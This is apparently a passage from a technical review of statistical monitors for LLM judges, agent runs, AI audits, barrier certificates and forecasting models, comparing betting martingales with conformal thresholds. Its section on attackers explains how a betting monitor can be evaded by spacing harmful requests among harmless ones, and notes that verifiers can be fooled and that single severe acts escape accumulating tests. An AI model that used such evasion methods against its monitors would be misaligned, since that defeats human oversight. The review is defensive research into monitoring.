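Li tested three changes to the judge. The lenient change replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the strict one gave the same model a harsher grading prompt, and the third lowered the grades artificially. Li ran 60 streams of 1,200 items per condition, with the change at item 300. One baseline was a z-test, rerun at the 5% level after every anchor, that compared the average gap in a recent window with the starting average. The other was Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, with a threshold calibrated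 on 60 unchanged streams.

The table gives the share of streams with an alarm after the change, with the median delay, measured in items, in brackets. HelpSteer2 consists of chatbot answers, and TL;DR consists of summaries.

| Data and method | False alarms | Lenient judge | Strict judge | Artificial shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, betting | 3% | 97% (498) | 97% (370) | 97% (120) |
| HelpSteer2, z-test | 75% | 73% (130) | 73% (138) | 73% (40) |
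| HelpSteer2, Page–Hinkley | 8% | 8% (555) | 65% (530) | 100% (295) |
| TL;DR, betting | 3% | 83% (555) | 100% (205) | 100% (140) |
| TL;DR, z-test | 67% | 83% (168) | 83% (72) | 83% (50) |
| TL;DR, Page–Hinkley | 3% | 40% (550) | 100% (248) | 100% (165) |

The z-test's short delays are weak evidence that it detects changes quickly, because it raises many false alarms. On HelpSteer2 it raised an alarm before the change in 16 of the 60 streams and after the change in the other 44. But it also raised alarms in 45 of 60 streams that never changed, so most of those 44 would probably have had an alarm even without the change. These false alarms come from repeating a test without correction. Any sequential correction would reduce them, so this result does not by itself favour betting over p-values.

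Page–Hinkley is the fairer comparison because its false-alarm rate was also within the 10% limit. It raised five false alarms in 60 streams and the betting monitor raised two, a difference that could easily be chance. The main advantage of betting was in detecting subtle changes. The betting monitor caught the lenient judge in 97% of the HelpSteer2 streams, compared with 8% for Page–Hinkley. Li describes the betting monitor as the fastest method with controlled false alarms for every change, but Page–Hinkley had a median delay five items shorter for the lenient judge on TL;DR, although it caught less than half as many cases.

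The good results also depended on the number of anchors. With 50 anchors and one regrading for every 20 answers, the betting monitor detected the lenient judge only 7% of the time on both datasets.

### Telling a bad product from a changed judge

A second set of bettors monitors the chatbot itself. For each topic and grading criterion, the null hypothesis is that the average grade is no more than 0.05 below a healthy level. A cheap judge grades every answer, and an expensive one grades about 30% of them to correct the cheap judge's errors. Each topic needed its own bets, because when Li pooled the topics, the monitor never detected a mild decline confined to one of them.

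If the bettors on the chatbot raise an alarm, the monitor waits up to 300 more items for an alarm from the anchors. If one comes, the verdict is "judge"; otherwise it is "system". With the strict prompt, this rule gave the correct verdict of "judge" in 110 of 120 HelpSteer2 runs and in all 120 TL;DR runs. (Li's abstract gives the second figure as 240, but the results table has only 120 runs.) With a wait of only 50 items, the HelpSteer2 figure fell to 91.

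With too few anchors, the bettors on the chatbot reacted first in 48 of 60 HelpSteer2 runs where only the judge had changed, and the rule wrongly attributed the change to the chatbot. Even with enough anchors, the monitor missed 17 of 60 real declines in the chatbot on HelpSteer2. When both the chatbot and the judge changed, the verdict was "judge" by design, so the chatbot's decline could go unnoticed until someone recalibrated the judge.

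### Stopping a single run

An operator may also want to stop a language model partway through an answer that is going wrong. Shuvom Sadhuka and colleagues proposed a betting method for this in 2025, called E-valuator. It uses a verifier, a separate model that scores the answer after each step. The null hypothesis is that the scores come from the distribution for runs that end successfully. The bettor's capital after t steps is the density ratio

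M = (density of the t scores among failed runs) / (density of the t scores among successful runs).

If both densities are known, M is a test martingale, so raising an alarm when M reaches 20 gives a false-alarm probability of at most 5%. This bound holds however the scores depend on one another and whenever the operator stops.

Nobody knows the densities, so E-valuator estimates their ratio from past runs with known outcomes. For each step it trains a classifier to estimate the probability f that a run will succeed, given the scores so far. If a share π of past runs succeeded, Bayes' rule gives

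M ≈ (1 − f)/f × π/(1 − π).

Suppose 80% of past runs succeeded and the classifier gives this one a 20% chance of success. Then M is 4 × 4 = 16, just below the threshold. If the classifier slightly underestimates the chance and outputs 10%, M is 9 × 4 = 36 and the alarm goes off. Ville's inequality doesn't cover such errors, so the exact guarantee no longer holds.

A second version, E-valuator-PAC, deals with this by finding the highest M in each of a separate set of successful calibration runs and choosing a threshold that few of those values exceed. Its guarantee comes from the calibration runs instead of Ville's inequality, and it holds only with high probability over the draw of those runs.

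### A simple threshold does about as well

The density ratio may be unnecessary if the threshold has to come from calibration data anyway. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) raise an alarm as soon as the verifier's score falls below a fixed limit. They choose the limit using conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction from coverage to other error rates. For example, with 99 safe calibration runs and a 5% target, they take the highest limit that would have raised an alarm in at most four of them, because (4 + 1)/100 = 0.05.

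This rule also accounts for repeated checks. A run sets off the alarm if its lowest score is below the limit, so each run contributes only one number, however many steps it has. The steps within a run may depend on one another, but complete runs must be exchangeable with the calibration runs. Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter version that keeps the false-alarm rate below the target for most calibration sets, rather than only on average over them.

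The experiments compared both thresholds with both versions of E-valuator, using the same verifier scores and calibration data. The first test used mathematics problems, of which Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% and Mistral-7B solved 26%. The second used conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers from a model, and the third used single exchanges from the FineHarm collection.

All the monitors kept false alarms within the target except the version of E-valuator that relies on Ville's inequality, which exceeded its limit on Mistral's answers at the 5% and 10% targets. That version caught the most wrong answers at strict targets, but only when it broke its false-alarm guarantee. E-valuator-PAC caught about as many wrong answers as the stricter threshold. It caught the most on the harmful conversations, while the thresholds did best on FineHarm.

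The thresholds usually raised the alarm earlier. On the mathematics problems, they flagged wrong answers about halfway through, while E-valuator flagged them much later. This comparison is somewhat unfair to E-valuator because each monitor's average delay covers only the wrong answers it caught. A monitor that also catches difficult cases near the end has a longer average delay, even if it is just as fast on the easy ones.

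The choice of verifier mattered more than the choice of test. With a false-alarm target near 30%, monitors that used a trained mathematics verifier caught over 90% of Mistral's wrong answers. Monitors that instead used Mistral's own confidence in its words as the score, which takes almost no computation, caught about half. On the harmful conversations, where the verifier was the general safety classifier Llama Guard, no monitor's detection rate reached 80%.

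Thresholds can also limit missed detections if they are calibrated on unsafe runs instead of safe ones. E-valuator cannot do this, because Ville's inequality limits only false alarms. In the mathematics test, however, keeping the rate of missed detections low produced many false alarms.

### Audits that look for trouble

Testers of AI systems usually look where they expect failures, follow up what they find, and stop when they have seen enough, rather than choosing cases at random. An ordinary significance test is not valid when testers work this way, but a betting test can be. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) test the null hypothesis that the system reaches a required accuracy in every group that makes up at least 5% of cases. In each round, the auditor chooses a group, draws a case from it at random and bets that the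 system's answer will be wrong.

Suppose the required accuracy is 85% and the auditor suspects 60%. A wrong answer multiplies the auditor's capital by 0.40/0.15, about 2.67, and a right one by 0.60/0.85, about 0.71. If every group meets the requirement, the expected multiplier is at most 1 whichever group the auditor picks, so the auditor can use all past results to choose the next group. If the auditor finds a group with 60% accuracy, the capital typically reaches 20 after about 16 cases.

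Zhou and colleagues first simulated systems with different degrees of weakness in chemistry, using 448 science questions. They repeated each audit 100 times with up to 250 labelled answers. The best strategy used each result to estimate where errors were likely, adapted its bets, and spread its starting capital over many starting times. It found the weakness much more often than audits with a sampling plan fixed in advance. An auditor who already knew the location of the weakness needed only 15 to 25 cases. No method reported a weakness in the system that had none.

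The auditor must draw questions at random within a group, because even a system that meets the requirement in every large group may have a few questions it nearly always gets wrong, and an auditor who hand-picked those could win unfairly. The appendix describes an auditor who instead picks the single question with the lowest predicted accuracy. This did no harm in the simulation, where the sound system had no questions below the required accuracy, but it would make the guarantee unreliable for a real system.

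The second test used an AI program that extracts patients' social circumstances, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. People had already labelled 81 notes in 28 categories. The program agreed with their labels 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. The required accuracy was 83%, which 11 categories failed to meet. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories. The same betting strategy again found the problem most often and needed the fewest labels, apart from an auditor that was given the weak categories in advance.

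Zhou and colleagues also test whether a system can pass an audit. The null hypothesis here is that every group the auditor chooses after a given number of cases, such as 40, falls below the required accuracy. They prove that no valid test can usefully reject this hypothesis before case 40, because the auditor might be about to find a weakness. Rejecting it counts as a pass but shows only that at least one group chosen after that point met the requirement. In the simulations, audits with fixed sampling plans often passed systems that had a serious weakness, so how much a pass shows depends on how thoroughly the auditor searched.

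### Agents that search and use tools

An AI agent may search for documents, call a calculator and then write an answer, and an error at any step can spoil the result. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, give each step a risk score between 0 and 1 and combine the scores into

1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂)...(1 − Sₜ).

Steps with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 give a combined score of about 0.50. Conformal risk control sets the highest combined score at which the system accepts a run. If a run scores higher, the system searches again, abstains or asks a person.

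In the most realistic test, the agent answered questions from public text passages, and the second half of the stream was harder. The target was for at most 8% of all runs to be both accepted and faulty. In the harder half, the rate was 35.5% for a rule that used only the final answer. It was 22.9% for a rule with a fixed threshold on the combined score, because the old calibration runs no longer resembled the new ones. The rate was 5.5% for ToolChain-CRC, which gives more weight to calibration runs similar to current ones.

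The 5.5% figure makes the system look safer than it was. It is the share of all the harder runs that were both faulty and accepted, so a system that accepted nothing would have had a rate of zero. ToolChain-CRC accepted only 13.6% of these runs, which means about 40% of the answers that users received came from faulty runs. However, the document search failed in 91% of the harder runs, so there were few good runs to accept.

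ToolChain-CRC also includes a betting alarm, and Opoku and Banahene use Ville's inequality to prove a limit on its false alarms. They report no false-alarm rate or detection delay for it, so their experiments support the acceptance rule, not the betting alarm. The alarm also needs the loss at each step while the agent is running, but the audited losses are available only afterwards. During a run, the agent has only risk scores, and the guarantee fails if those scores understate the chance of loss or overstate the losses that happen.

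Dependence between steps can also cause alarms when the average error rate is within the claimed limit. Suppose an agent makes errors in 2% of its steps, but always in groups of five, because one bad search spoils the steps that follow. The earlier bet against a 5% error rate multiplies the capital by 5.75 after each error, so two errors in a row turn a capital of 1 into 33 and set off the alarm. The average is well below 5%, but after the first error in a group, the next one is certain. Ville's inequality requires the probability of an error to be at most 5% after every history, which is a much stronger condition than a 5% average. Treating each complete run as one observation avoids this problem, but gives no warning during the run.

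### Betting against a safety certificate

Engineers can sometimes monitor a robot without labels, because the null hypothesis concerns quantities they can compute from its position and speed. A barrier certificate assigns each state of the system a nonnegative number B that is at least 1 in every unsafe state. If the expected value of B never increases from one step to the next, B is a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, a system that starts with B = 0.02 then has at most a 2% chance of ever becoming unsafe.

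Engineers often train a neural network to serve as B, and such a network may be wrong in places or fail when conditions change. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, test the certificate by betting that B will rise. The multiplier is

1 + λ × (increase in B),

with a stake λ of at most 1/B, so that the capital can't become negative. If B rises from 0.10 to 0.15 and the bettor has staked the maximum of 10, the capital grows by half.

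If a monitor always stakes the maximum, its capital equals B divided by B's starting value. When B starts at 0.10, the monitor raises an alarm only once B reaches 2, but the system may be unsafe as soon as B reaches 1. Cao and colleagues instead choose the stake from recent changes in B and stop betting when B has been falling, which preserves capital for a later rise. They do not claim that this strategy is always faster.

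They also vary the alarm threshold over a run of 400 steps. The default threshold starts about 55 times higher than usual and falls to its usual level by the end, which prevents alarms over brief disturbances at the start. An alternative starts 2.7 times lower than usual to catch early problems sooner. With a nominal false-alarm limit of 5%, this alternative guarantees only that the false-alarm rate stays below about 14%. Cao and colleagues show that any fixed schedule that dips below the usual threshold loses the original guarantee for some betting processes.

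The tests covered simulated systems and a robot controller that turns images and instructions into movements. The controller had fewer unsafe runs when an alarm triggered a prepared safety response. Monitoring took only 0.43 milliseconds per step.

An alarm means that the certificate no longer fits the system. It is not a prediction of danger, and the system can drift into an unsafe state without an alarm if its behaviour remains consistent with the certificate. The false-alarm limit applies to each run separately, so an operator who wants one limit for all runs must divide it among them, and raising an alarm in any run then requires stronger evidence.

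### Real streams that are never exchangeable

The most unfavourable result comes from *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026), which used a conformal test martingale to decide when to update a filter that corrects the errors of large pretrained forecasting models. The null hypothesis was exchangeability, with a false-alarm limit of 5%. The monitor raised an alarm in at most one of 60 runs on artificial exchangeable data, but in all 135 runs on clean data from five real forecasting streams.

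Successive forecasting errors tend to be similar, because a model that underestimates demand today will probably underestimate it tomorrow. The errors are then not exchangeable even if nothing has gone wrong, so the monitor correctly rejects exchangeability, and its alarms are consistent with Ville's inequality. But an alarm that goes off in every run doesn't help the operator decide when to intervene.

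Dependence of this kind can produce an alarm quickly. If 90% of p-values fall in the same half of the interval from 0 to 1 as the previous one, a bettor who knows this typically reaches 20 times their starting capital after about eight observations.

A system that learns while in use creates a similar problem. If the model updates after every observation and the monitor uses the model's latest error as the score, the scores shrink as the model improves, so they are not exchangeable even if the incoming data are. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) studies this failure in models that adapt during use. Scoring every observation with a frozen copy of the model avoids this problem, but then the monitor no longer tests the model that users rely on.

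Conformal test martingales can also miss real changes. In simulations where class proportions changed, Podkopaev and Ramdas found that many of the martingales never detected the change, even when it was sudden. Giving the bettor a warm start helped, but only a small fraction of the martingales detected a change that lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

Changing the null hypothesis can reduce unwanted alarms. Li uses anchors to keep changes in the questions from affecting the test, and Prinster and colleagues use weights to account for a shift in the inputs. Neither method would make dependent forecasting errors exchangeable.

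### Attackers and single acts

None of the experiments used an attacker who adapted to the monitor. Schirmer and colleagues used recorded conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, so nobody could change tactics after seeing an alarm. They list the verifier's weakness against deliberate attacks as a limitation.

An attacker affects detection more than false alarms. The false-alarm guarantee concerns safe runs, which may not change. But a new kind of attack makes unsafe runs differ from those used for calibration, so a guarantee about missed detections no longer holds. E-valuator has no guarantee about missed detections, but it may also miss a new attack if the attack's scores resemble those of successful runs, because its estimated density ratio may then stay low.

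An attacker who knows the bets can also space out the harmful requests. The bet against a 5% error rate loses money in the long run if the actual rate is below about 14%, so an attacker who follows each harmful request with seven harmless ones would escape detection. Smaller stakes would eventually expose this attacker, but only after many more harmful requests.

A single severe act leaves no time to accumulate evidence. If the null hypothesis allows an event with probability r, no fair bet on that event can multiply the capital by more than 1/r. With ToolChain-CRC's target of 8%, one failure can multiply the capital by at most 12.5, which is not enough to take it from 1 to 20. A bet on a much rarer event can pay enough but, as with the one-in-a-million disaster, only after the harm is done. If an agent is about to delete a database or transfer money, the operator needs a check that can block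 the action. A threshold on a verifier's score can do this if the verifier scores the action before the agent takes it, although an attacker may be able to fool the verifier.

### From experiments to live systems

None of the studies of language models and agents tested their monitors on a product's live traffic. Li used two real changes of judge, but assembled the streams from public datasets. Zhou and colleagues replayed an audit on clinical notes that people had already labelled, so they did not test whether hospital staff could supply labels quickly enough during use. Opoku and Banahene used real text retrieval but scripted tools, and they say the next step is a production agent built on a language model.

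Software for such monitors is now available. The MAPIE library includes a test for harmful shifts. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes the package nonconform, which computes conformal test martingales and can spread the starting capital over many starting times. The usual false-alarm limit applies only if each bet is fair given the earlier p-values, and the software can't check whether this holds for the user's data.

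Han and Qu recommend that anyone who proposes such a monitor for dependent data also report how often it raises false alarms. Before relying on a monitor, an operator can check this by running it on several long stretches of ordinary data from the system and counting the alarms. Shuffled data would not be enough, because shuffling removes the dependence that set off the alarms in Han and Qu's experiment.
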